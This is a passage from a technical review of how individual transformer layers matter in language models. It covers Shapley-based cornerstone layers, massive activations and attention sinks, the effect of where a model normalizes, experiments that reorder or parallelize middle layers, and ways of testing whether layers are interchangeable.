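where I is the information that groupings C and D share and H is the information in each one. Identical groupings score 1. For math, the score fell sharply at layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama. For trivia, it stayed nearly flat in both models. Since a model must also predict the next token in trivia text, the drop probably does not mark a general change from input to output. Nepal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It used a single prompt per task, and they suggest that the trivia prompt may simply have had less variety in its tokens.

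A general boundary could still go undetected if the other layers compensated for its loss well enough to predict ordinary words but not exact symbols. The parenthesis errors give this idea some support, because Qwen's layer 23 matters for both brackets and arithmetic. Measuring the KL divergence at each token after removing that layer would help test it. If layer 23 is a general boundary, removing it should change the predictions for nearly all tokens, whereas if it is a specialized step, the changes should mainly affect digits, brackets and other symbols that have to be exact.

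## How massive activations and normalization decide which layers are indispensable

The layers that matter for math differ from model to model, but deletion studies of language models agree that removing one of the first few layers can ruin performance on every task. The transition layer hypothesis predicts damage across all tasks, though these layers come very early for a change from input to output. Much of the damage instead comes from losing an enormous value that an early layer writes into the hidden state of the first token and that the rest of the model relies on.

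Sources number layers differently, so all layer numbers here count from 0.

### Cornerstone layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, measured how much the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer contribute to accuracy. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If v(S) is the model's accuracy when only the parts in the set S are active, the Shapley value of part i out of n parts is

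φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summed over all sets S that lack part i. This is the average gain from adding part i, over every order in which one could assemble the model.

Shapley values can detect the contribution of parts that back each other up, which single deletions miss. Suppose a model has two parts and scores 70 percent with either or both of them, but 25 percent with neither. Deleting one part leaves accuracy at 70 percent. Adding a part gains 45 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each part's Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 22.5 points.

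Shapley values cannot be calculated exactly for a real model, since the 64 parts of Llama 3 8B form 2⁶⁴ sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed at most four parts at a time, and only neighboring ones, which takes about 250 altered models. They argue that a model missing many parts performs at chance anyway, and that distant parts interact weakly. But this shortcut cannot detect when a part is backed up by another more than two layers away. It also makes the Shapley values depend on small deletions, so they are not an independent check on the single-deletion results.

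The tests covered Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six benchmarks with fixed answer options. In each model, three early parts, which Zhang and colleagues call cornerstone layers, accounted for 29 to 38 percent of the total Shapley value. In both Llama models, two of the three are the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 0. The third is the feed-forward part of layer 1 in Llama 3 8B and of layer 3 in Llama 3 70B. Removing a single cornerstone usually reduced a Llama model's accuracy to chance. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.3 points in the 8B model and 36.7 in the 70B model, compared with 1.6 and 0.9 points when one of the other parts was removed.

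Mixtral depends less on its cornerstones. Each of its feed-forward parts has eight "experts", and a router picks two of them for each token. Removing a cornerstone lowered its score by 23.5 points on average, and the model stayed above chance on five of the six benchmarks. Yet its top three parts had the largest share of the Shapley total, 37.5 percent. A share only compares parts within one model, so it does not measure how badly the model fails without them.

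Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that cornerstones process the embeddings and so lay the foundation for all later layers. This resembles Lad and colleagues' conclusion that the first layer extends the embedding, but it doesn't explain why the feed-forward part of layer 3 matters so much in the 70B model when those of layers 1 and 2 do not.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of a hidden state, usually at the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward parts add them to the residual stream. The residual connections then carry them through the middle layers, whose updates to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or a few parts cancel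 them by adding opposite values.

The feed-forward part of these models multiplies two linear functions of its input. In the coordinates that spike, the result is approximately

update ≈ λ · (s · h)²,

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a large number. Since normalization gives h the length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, the update equals λ · d · cos²θ, with θ the angle between h and s. Take d = 4,096. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an update of about 3,300λ, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 10λ. Only tokens close to the trigger direction produce a spike.

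The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map moves it toward s. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98 percent of vocabulary items produced a spike when they came first, so the spike contains almost no information about the text.

The next layer divides the first token's hidden state by its length before using it. That length is now huge, so every coordinate without a spike shrinks to nearly zero, and later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the first token is. Many attention heads use this nearly constant vector as a default target, so the first token attracts a large share of their attention regardless of its meaning. This is called an attention sink. A head that attends mainly to the first token adds very little to the residual stream, so the sink roughly switches the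 head off.

### Removing the spike

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed the spike by deleting only the first token's feed-forward update at the layer where the spike emerges. The first token kept its attention update, and all other tokens kept both updates.

In Llama 3 8B, they did this at layer 0. Normally, 85 to 100 percent of the attention heads in the affected layers give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average. After the deletion, no head did. The intervention also removed what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression. They stack the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix with singular values σⱼ and compute

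H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σ².

A low H means nearly all of the matrix's total squared size lies along one direction. In the intact model, H falls to 0.02 bits, but without the first token's update it stays at 0.4 to 0.5.

In other models the spike forms in stages, at layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B and at layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M. Deleting the first token's update at one stage only partly reduced the compression, while deleting the update at every stage eliminated the compression. The spike is less closely linked to attention sinks, which persisted in some models after the compression was gone.

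The compression comes mostly from the length of the first token's hidden state. If M is the squared length of that state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest pⱼ is at least M / (M + R). If the first token's state has length 1,000 and a hundred others have length 1, at least 99.99 percent of the total squared length lies along one direction, even if the layer has not changed the other hundred tokens.

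In Pythia 410M, this collapse comes at layer 5 whatever the text. The change is sharp and caused by that layer's own update, so layer 5 has every formal feature of a transition layer. But the change affects mainly one token, and that token's state afterward describes neither the input nor the next word.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information across tokens in the first 20 percent of their depth, work on compressed representations until about 85 percent, and then refine their predictions, with the activation spike marking the boundaries. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the normalization, and their results suggest that models don't need a spike to do this.

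| Normalization | Largest activation | Share of attention sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each part (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each part | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each part, and before it only for the vectors that set attention | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The spikes nearly vanished in the last two designs, while the sinks remained and perplexity did not get worse. A language model can therefore do without massive activations if it never learns to use them.

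A trained model that does use massive activations may depend on them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced these activations to one layer in each of ten models. In Qwen3 4B, their main example, it was the same layer for texts of ten tokens and of more than a thousand. They then hid the largest coordinates of the first token from the attention parts of a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B. Accuracy fell to roughly chance, from 80.3 to 49.2 percent on a test with two options and from 86.7 to 29.1 percent on one with four. Hiding randomly chosen coordinates reduced accuracy less, to 56.0 and 57.5 percent. Since the intervention alters only the first token, the model evidently needs that token's state to answer questions about the rest of the text.

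The word "single" in the title is slightly too strong. Sun and colleagues found that two feed-forward parts create the spike in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages in two other models.

### Where the two sets of layers coincide

If the spike makes a layer indispensable, the layers that create it should be among the most damaging to delete. The table compares the layers that create the spike with the most damaging deletions in five models. It includes the single-layer deletions by Basu and colleagues in Llama 2 7B and by Song, Wang and colleagues in Qwen3 8B. The last column draws partly on *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), which located the spike in several model families.

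| Model | Severe damage from a single deletion | Feed-forward part that creates the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 1 (Oh and colleagues) or 0 (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 3 (Oh and colleagues) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1, with less damage | 1 (Oh and colleagues) |
| Llama 2 7B | Layers 0 and 1 | 1 (Sun and colleagues) |
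| Qwen3 8B | Layers 6, 23 and 35, on math problems | 6 (Sun and colleagues) |

In every row, a layer that creates the spike is also indispensable. In both columns, the position moves from 1 to 3 between the two Llama 3 models, so the agreement isn't just due to both kinds of layer tending to come early. The match is less certain for Mixtral, since Zhang and colleagues give the last cornerstone layer as 1 in one place and 3 in another.

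A match in position does not prove that the spike causes the damage, because the same feed-forward part also updates all the other tokens. Oh and colleagues come close to proving that it does for Llama 3. They fed the model its start-of-text token and found the five most active neurons in the feed-forward part that creates the spike. Then they disabled either those five neurons or all the others in that part. The scores are averages over five benchmarks on which guessing gives 40 percent.

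| Model | Intact | Five neurons disabled | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In the 8B model, disabling five neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 1, which hold about 0.0005 percent of the model's weights, does as much harm as removing a whole cornerstone. Keeping only those five neurons in the feed-forward part preserves nearly all of the accuracy, so that part is a cornerstone mainly because it creates the spike. Its other neurons are also useful, since average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 21.0 without them. They matter more in the 70B model, including for accuracy.

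In Qwen3 8B, the spike may explain the damage at layer 6, but it can't explain the damage at layers 23 and 35. Layer 35 helps cancel the spike at the first token, but no layer follows it, so a failure to cancel the spike there would hardly affect the predictions for later tokens.

Mixtral and Gemma 2 show how much the design matters. In the Mixtral layer that creates the spike, the router sends the first token overwhelmingly to one expert, even though Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's resilience to the division of work among experts. Disabling that expert's 50 most active neurons reduced performance considerably but did not make the model collapse. Gemma 2, which normalizes the output of each part as well as its input, lost almost no performance even when Oh and colleagues disabled every neuron in the feed-forward part they targeted. They found no attention sinks in this family.

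The location of the spike is still disputed for some models. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 6 in the instruction-tuned version, whereas in the closely related Llama 3 8B it is at layer 1. These numbers assume that Shi and colleagues count layers from 1, which makes their Qwen results agree with those of Sun and colleagues. The reported layer may depend on whether a study looks for the first large value or the largest jump.

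### What the first layer does

The spike explains the later cornerstones better than it explains layer 0. In Llama 3 70B, layer 3 produces the spike, yet both parts of layer 0 are also indispensable. In Pythia 410M, the main jump comes at layer 5, but the deletion studies of Pythia models found catastrophic damage only at the first layer. A spike that builds up over several layers can partly survive the loss of one. The alternative explanation, that layer 0 completes the embedding, fits these cases and the high-entropy predictions that Lad and colleagues saw after deleting the first layer.

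But the two explanations can overlap. Layer 0 also updates the first token, and without that update the token may not point in the direction that triggers a spike in a later layer. This would explain how, in Llama 3 8B, layer 1 can create the spike, as Oh and colleagues found, while deleting the first token's update at layer 0 prevents it, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found. The attention part of layer 0 might be indispensable partly for the same reason.

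One could separate the explanations by measuring accuracy after deleting layer 0's updates at the first token only, and again after deleting them at all the other tokens only. The first deletion should do most of the damage if the spike is responsible, and the second should do most of it if layer 0 completes the embedding. Current evidence favors the embedding explanation for layer 0 and the spike explanation for layers such as 1 and 3. Under either explanation, the damage has little to do with a transition from input to output.

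Models can also lose their dependence on the spike fairly quickly. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for 579 steps while randomly dropping weights of the five critical neurons, less often as training went on. After ordinary fine-tuning with a method called DoRA, disabling three of these neurons reduced average accuracy from 76.1 to 40.3 percent. After fine-tuning with random dropping, it reduced accuracy only from 76.4 to 72.7 percent. Random dropping helped much less with LoRA, another common method, and accuracy still fell to 47.7 percent. At least in the DoRA model, the three neurons went from indispensable to nearly optional, even though fine-tuning trained only small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged.

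### Pre-LN and Post-LN

Massive activations concern a few early layers. The broader pattern, in which deep layers seem to matter less than early ones, depends on where a model normalizes. Nearly all current language models use the Pre-LN design, in which each part reads a normalized copy of the stream. The older Post-LN design normalizes the stream itself after each update. For an input x, an attention or feed-forward part F and a normalization LN, the two designs compute

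Pre-LN: x + F(LN(x))

Post-LN: LN(x + F(x)).

In a Pre-LN model, the residual stream grows with depth, which is partly why deep layers turn the hidden state so little. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream. After l updates the stream has length √l, and the next update turns it by an angle whose tangent is 1/√l. This angle is 45 degrees after one update and about 10 degrees after thirty. Post-LN rescales the stream to a standard size after each update, so late updates keep their relative weight.

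Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, explain how this affects training. The derivative of normalization is roughly 1/σ, where σ is the spread of the values in the vector, and σ grows above 1 as training proceeds. The derivative of a part's output with respect to its input is then

Pre-LN: I + F′/σ

Post-LN: (I + F′)/σ,

where I is the identity and F′ is the derivative of F. In a deep Pre-LN layer, σ is large, F′/σ fades, and the layer comes close to passing its input through unchanged. In a Post-LN model, every normalization shrinks the whole training signal on its way back to the early layers. With σ = 1.5, twelve normalizations weaken it about 130-fold. Pre-LN therefore tends to leave the deep layers undertrained and Post-LN the early ones.

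To test this, Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer Llama models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalization. They fine-tuned both, deleted one layer at a time and measured accuracy on a set of simple science questions. In the Pre-LN model, deleting almost any layer after the first did negligible harm. In the Post-LN model, deleting any of layers 0 to 7 did little harm, but layers 9 to 11 were critical. The two models had almost the same perplexity before fine-tuning, 26.78 and 26.95, so a difference in quality does not explain why they depended on different layers.

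Larger public models show the same contrast. The early layers matter most in Llama 2 7B, a Pre-LN model, while the deep layers matter most in BERT-Large, a Post-LN model. Deleting layer 2 or 3 of BERT-Large slightly improved its score. But the two models also differ in training data and training task, so the small matched pair is better evidence.

Both models are tiny, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a coarse measure for them. Deletion also differs slightly between the two designs, because deleting a whole Post-LN layer removes normalization steps from the main path. Li and colleagues conclude that Pre-LN is the root cause of weak deep layers in large language models. Their experiment shows that normalization alone can reverse the profile in a small model, but not how much of the profile normalization explains in a large one.

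Their own design, Mix-LN, uses Post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN in the rest. At 130 million parameters, it lowered perplexity to 26.07, and deleting deep layers did more damage than in the pure Pre-LN model, so the deep layers were contributing more.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the Pre-LN problem its common name and bases its analysis on the same growth of the residual stream. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, observed nearly exponential growth in a Pre-LN model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's deep layers would have to learn ever larger updates to have the same relative effect on the stream.

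SiameseNorm keeps two residual streams, X and Y, which share the same layers. Leaving out some minor scaling, each part computes

O = F(X + LN(Y)), then X ← LN(X + O) and Y ← Y + O.

In SiameseNorm, stream X stays at a fixed size, as in Post-LN, while stream Y grows freely and keeps training stable, as in Pre-LN. After training on 100 billion tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter SiameseNorm model had a perplexity of 10.43, versus 10.84 for the Pre-LN version. Across the tested layers, deleting a single layer raised the SiameseNorm model's loss more than it raised the Pre-LN model's. *SiameseNorm* presents this as evidence that the model makes better use of its layers.

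The greater damage could also just mean that the model is more fragile, since each deletion now disturbs two streams. A separate comparison supports the first reading. Among models with about 390 million parameters, Pre-LN reached its best perplexity with 17 layers and did slightly worse with 33. SiameseNorm did best with 33, so it benefited from the extra depth.

### Consequences for locating a transition

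The damage from deleting a layer therefore depends partly on the architecture, specifically on where the model normalizes and whether that layer helps create a spike. This undermines several arguments about a transition layer.

In Llama 3 8B, most of the accuracy lost by removing the feed-forward part of layer 1 comes from losing five neurons that put a nearly constant vector at the first token. Severe damage from deleting an early layer therefore does not show that the representation changes from input to output there. Late updates in a Pre-LN model are small relative to the residual stream, so deleting a layer in the deep half can do little damage even if the output is not yet prepared.

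The depth at which damage levels off also can't serve as a boundary between an input stage and an output stage. It would put the boundary near opposite ends of the stack in the two matched 130-million-parameter models, although they predict text about equally well. Normalization might actually move the transition, but deletion damage can't show whether it does. Testing that would require measuring in both models how far the hidden states have moved from the current token toward the next.

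Even in an unaltered model, any statistic that pools the hidden states of all tokens can jump at the layer where the spike appears and again where it disappears. Leaving out the first token is a simple precaution, though some models also produce spikes at periods and line breaks.

Losing the spike disrupts a model's work in general, so the spike is a weaker explanation for damage limited to certain tasks. In Qwen2.5 7B, the spike arises at layers 3 and 4 and disappears at layers 26 and 27, so creating or canceling it does not explain why layer 23 is critical for math.

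## Running the middle layers in random, reversed or parallel order

Deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbor leaves the other layers at or near their depth in training. Scrambling a long run of layers is a harder test. If the representation changed from input to output somewhere inside the run, many layers would receive hidden states from the wrong side of the change.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B and on BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. If the middle layers can all work from the same kind of input, changing their order should not ruin the model's output.

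The Llama models kept their original weights in these tests. BERT's results are weaker evidence because its standard evaluation includes fine-tuning on each task, so it could adapt to its new layer order. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested BERT with its own weights frozen, training only the output part for each task.

### Six ways to run the middle layers

Every variant keeps the first few and last few layers in place and changes how the layers between them run. The altered range starts small, at the center of the model, and widens. The table shows each variant for an eight-layer model with layers 3 to 6 altered.

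| Variant | Layers in the order they run |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Skip | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| Reverse | 1, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3, 7, 8 |
| Random order | For example 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7, 8 |
| Parallel | 1, 2, then 3 to 6 side by side on the same input, then 7 and 8 on the average of their outputs |
| Looped parallel | The same, but the average goes through layers 3 to 6 again, for three passes in the main test |
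| Center copies | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 8 |

The random-order results are averages over ten shuffles. The center layer is layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 12 in BERT-Large.

### The ranking of damage

Sun and colleagues rescaled Llama's benchmark scores so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1, then took the median over five benchmarks. The variants, from least to most damaging, were looped parallel, random order, reverse, parallel, skip and center copies. As the range of altered layers widened, scores fell quickly to chance with center copies and declined gradually with the other variants.

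Random order did less damage than skipping the same layers, so the layers must contribute something useful even at the wrong depth. A layer that could not use its input would add only noise, and the model would do better without it. Random order also did less damage than reverse order, probably because a shuffle leaves about half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while a reversal leaves none.

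Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, give perplexities for similar changes to Llama 2 7B.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs, with the pairs in their original order | 9.1 |

The rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the typical probability of the actual next token falls by about a third. The shuffled model still works but predicts text much less well, although they call the effect surprisingly low. Shuffling the early layers or the last two did far more damage.

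In Sun and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B degraded more, especially when layers were reordered. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters to models of the same size grown during training by repeatedly inserting copies of middle layers. All of them tolerated swaps of single layers, except near the input. Swapping larger blocks degraded the ordinary model more than the grown ones, and swapping blocks of eight layers reduced its performance to chance. Yet the intact models had similar loss on held-out text. How much a model depends on layer order is therefore partly a result of how it was trained, and cannot be inferred from its loss.

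### Why looping helps the parallel layers

Averaging puts the parallel variant at a disadvantage. If M layers with updates f₁ to f_M all receive the hidden state x, the average of their outputs is

(1/M) Σ (x + fᵢ(x)) = x + (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x).

Each update shrinks to 1/M of its size, so with ten parallel layers the model gets only a tenth of their combined update. Calvo González and colleagues add the updates at full size instead:

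x + Σ fᵢ(x).

In their tests, parallel layers did about as well as shuffled ones. Sun and colleagues ranked parallel layers below even reversed ones, possibly because of the shrunken updates.

This could also explain why looping helps. If the updates change little from one pass to the next, K passes give approximately

x + (K/M) Σ fᵢ(x),

which reaches the full combined update when K equals M. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, except when they ran nearly the whole model in parallel. They explain the benefit with their analogy. A painter of wheels may add nothing until someone has painted a car, so a second pass gives that painter something to work on. Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing looped layers with a single pass at full size would help to separate them.

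*FFN Fusion* (2025) ran sequences of feed-forward parts in parallel in much larger models, with 49 to 253 billion parameters, with minimal loss of ability. The attention parts had already been removed from those stretches of the model, so the result does not apply directly to complete layers.

### Do the middle layers share a representation?

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model has three representation spaces, one for the first few layers, one for the middle layers and one for the last layer or two. They think the middle layers share a space but perform different operations in it.

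Part of the evidence is the cosine similarity between hidden states at different depths. In Llama 2 13B, the layers fall into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the long middle, and the last one or two layers. Llama 2 7B has two beginning layers and two ending layers. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters all have only one ending layer. Sun and colleagues infer that the number of beginning layers grows in proportion to depth, but report that the proportion shrinks in larger Pythia models.

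High cosine similarity is weak evidence that later layers can use two hidden states in the same way. Neighboring hidden states are bound to be similar, because each is the previous one plus an update. A few large coordinates can also dominate the result, as in Pythia 12B. Suppose two hidden states both have the value 10 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 3. Their cosine similarity is still 100/109, or about 0.92. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five such coordinates often dominate cosine similarity in language models without dominating the models' behavior.

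Removing layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, cut accuracy by 66 percent on average over ten datasets, according to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Yet the layer barely changes the hidden state as measured by cosine similarity. By that measure, its input and output should belong to the same space, but the later layers evidently could not use the input in place of the output. The paper also proves that a model can fall from perfect accuracy to zero when it loses a layer whose cosine change is arbitrarily small.

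Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity only suggests a shared space. They put more weight on the match between the similarity map and the layers that the model can lose or swap. Reordering is even better evidence because it tests whether the layers can work with each other's hidden states. If each middle layer needed a format that only its predecessor could supply, reversing the layers would give them all unusable inputs, and skipping them would work better.

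The middle layers may use a common format and still need a particular neighbor just before them. In the painter analogy, each layer adds strokes that stay on the canvas, which does not fit the corrections between neighboring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. Running two such layers in parallel removes the correction, since neither receives the other's update.

### Do they perform different functions?

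Replacing the middle layers with copies of the center layer badly damages the model, and Sun and colleagues infer from this that the middle layers perform different functions. Skipping the middle layers removes the same functions but does much less damage, so the extra damage must come from running the center layer repeatedly.

If the center layer adds an update u each time, ten copies add about 10u, which can move the hidden state far outside the range that later layers were trained on. An appendix to the paper supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues altered only a few layers at the center of Llama 2 7B. Skipping them preserved the usual pattern of similarities, but repeating the center layer made the hidden states drift apart. The researchers conclude that repetition pushes the hidden state out of the shared space.

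So the failure of the model when its middle layers are replaced with copies of the center layer does not prove that those layers do different things. The model does better with the layers in random order than with them skipped, which shows that they do something useful. Its performance also depends on their order, which shows that they are not all identical, since reordering identical layers would change nothing. Neither result shows how different their functions are.

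### The first and last layers

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the first and last layers use separate spaces. Skipping an early layer is catastrophic for performance, but this may only be because the model loses the embedding step or the massive activation, which layer 1 creates in Llama 2 7B.

Moving a late layer earlier could hurt performance for a similar reason. Late layers cancel the massive activation, so if one ran too early, the middle layers might have to run without it. A drop in performance after shuffling the last layers therefore does not show that they use a different format for predictions.

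*LayerShuffle* (2024) ran all the layers of an image transformer, including the first and last, in arbitrary order. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6 to 0.13 percent, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A model of the same design trained with random layer orders reached 62.8 percent in arbitrary order and 75.2 percent in the normal order. A transformer can therefore learn to work without a fixed layer order, with some loss of accuracy, but it does not learn this from ordinary training.

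Reordering all of a model's layers does not always ruin it. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Shuffling the layers lowered its average accuracy over 60 datasets from 80.6 to 65.0 percent, while completely reversing them lowered it to 68.2 percent. Reversing did less harm than shuffling, unlike in Llama 2, so the ranking of the variants may depend on the kind of model.

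### Tasks that depend on layer order

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell most under nearly all the variants. Sun and colleagues describe ARC as a test of abstract reasoning, though the version they used consists of science exam questions. Scores on common-sense tests, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, fell more slowly. When the layers ran in parallel, scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

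In one example, the intact Llama 2 7B correctly worked out the cost of three sets of clothes. The version with parallel layers set up the same calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50 and 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126.

GSM8K also requires the model to write a long answer, which makes any damage more visible. But the pattern is similar on difficult multiple-choice questions. Calvo González and colleagues ran pairs of neighboring layers in parallel over increasingly long stretches of Llama 2 7B.

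| Layers run in parallel pairs | MMLU | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 80.1% |
| 14 to 28 | 45.3% | 78.5% |
| 12 to 28 | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| 10 to 28 | 35.2% | 78.3% |

MMLU scores held up at first and then dropped sharply, while PIQA scores hardly changed. Answer length cannot explain this difference, since both tests have fixed options. As in the pruning experiments, the number of altered layers and their depth change together, so the drop does not show where a transition occurs. When Calvo González and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 of its layers running in parallel pairs, its MMLU score rose from 84 to 94 percent of the original model's score.

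The corrections between neighboring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found may help explain why arithmetic is so sensitive to layer order. In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were more frequent at numbers, dates, brackets and line breaks than at ordinary words. A line break had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". If the model relies on these corrections to handle numbers, changing the order of its layers should hurt calculations more than general word knowledge. Nobody has tested this link directly.

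### What a random order rules out

Suppose the shuffled range includes layer k, the layers below k can use only an input format, and the layers above it can use only an output format. A random order puts each of the other layers in the range on the wrong side of k half the time, and a reversal puts all of them on the wrong side. Performance should collapse once the range includes k and a few layers on either side.

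The gradual decline in Llama 2 7B's performance is strong evidence against a fixed transition layer within the reordered range. The random-order curve alone would be less convincing, because averaging ten shuffles could blend orders that work with orders that fail completely. But a reversal is a single order, and it also led to a gradual decline. The shuffle of layers 15 to 25 is another useful check, because that range includes the midpoint and the point two thirds of the way up, where studies of other models have placed a transition.

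The reordering results do not rule out a transition layer that only adds a prediction and erases nothing, because lower layers could still work after such a layer and higher layers might partly work before it. The median over five benchmarks also might not show a complete failure on two of them, so these results are better evidence about general language ability than about arithmetic.

A sharp transition also remains possible in the layers that stayed in place. But Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between the middle and the end that is only one or two layers before the output. If the model began to prepare its output there, it would do so much later than most measurements on unaltered models suggest.

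### Four tests of whether layers are interchangeable

Layers can be interchangeable in ways other than tolerating a new order. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia compares four tests of interchangeability, which are easiest to see by asking whether layers 2 and 3 of a four-layer model are equivalent.

| Test | Layers that run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1, 3, 3, 4 and then 1, 2, 2, 4 | Whether one layer can do the other's work |
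| Interchange | 1, 3, 2, 4 | Whether their order matters |
| Deletion | 1, 3, 4 | Whether the model needs layer 2 at all |
| Averaging | 1, a layer with the average weights of 2 and 3, 4 | Whether their weights are compatible |

Interchange is an ordinary swap. Garcia measures the first two tests by KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over a set of prompts. For replacement, the distance is the larger of the two directions:

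d(i, j) = max( KL(p ‖ p with layer j in place of i), KL(p ‖ p with layer i in place of j) ).

Taking the maximum of the two directions instead of the mean makes replacement look somewhat worse. In Qwen3 8B, it raises the average replacement distance from about 0.75 to 1.13. This difference is too small to explain the largest gaps between the tests.

In GPT-2 Medium, replacement and interchange distances broadly agree, and the closest pair has a distance of about 0.04 on both. In Qwen3 8B they disagree strongly. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart, 18 have an interchange distance below 0.10, but none has a replacement distance that low. Interchanging layers 25 and 26 gives a KL divergence of 0.056, while replacing one with the other gives 0.334, so neither layer can substitute for the other even though their order matters little.

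In Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of adjacent layers pass both tests. The replacement distance is below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs, and Garcia reports an interchange distance below 0.10 for all 31. The interchange result is surprising because it includes the first two layers, and swapping the first layer ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested.

The choice of test also affects which layers look safe to remove. The table shows what happened when Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3 8B.

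| How Garcia chose the layers | Layers removed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low interchange distance, within layers 15 to 21 | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Low interchange distance, spread out | 17, 21, 26 | 15.3% |
| At random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% |
| Low Block Influence | 7, 11, 17 | 20.3% |
| CKA | 7, 9, 17 | 24.3% |
| Low replacement distance | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |

Garcia emphasizes that removing the layers chosen by the replacement test did 4.7 times as much damage as removing those chosen by the interchange test. That ratio comes from the first row, where Garcia also restricted the choice to one region of the model. With the spread-out set, the ratio is about 3, and the interchange test is only slightly better than random choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the layers chosen by either test did almost the same damage. For Mistral 7B, Garcia removed the same layers for both tests,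 so those results can't be used to compare them.

Over all the tested pairs of neighboring layers in Qwen3 8B, however, replacement distance tracked the damage from deletion more closely than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. A measure can rank most layers well and still be wrong about the lowest-ranked ones. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for replacement distance was −0.23. Garcia reads this as support for the measure, but a negative value means that cutting more similar pairs did slightly more damage.

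Averaging layers' weights gives the results that differ most from those of the other tests. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium are the closest pair by replacement distance, and removing layer 5 does little harm, but merging the two by averaging their weights raises perplexity by 677 percent. Two layers can apparently have similar effects even though their weights produce those effects in incompatible ways.

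Training widens the gap between replacement distance and interchange distance. In Pythia 1.4B, the average gap grew from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. Layers therefore become harder to replace as they specialize, even if neighboring layers can still be swapped.

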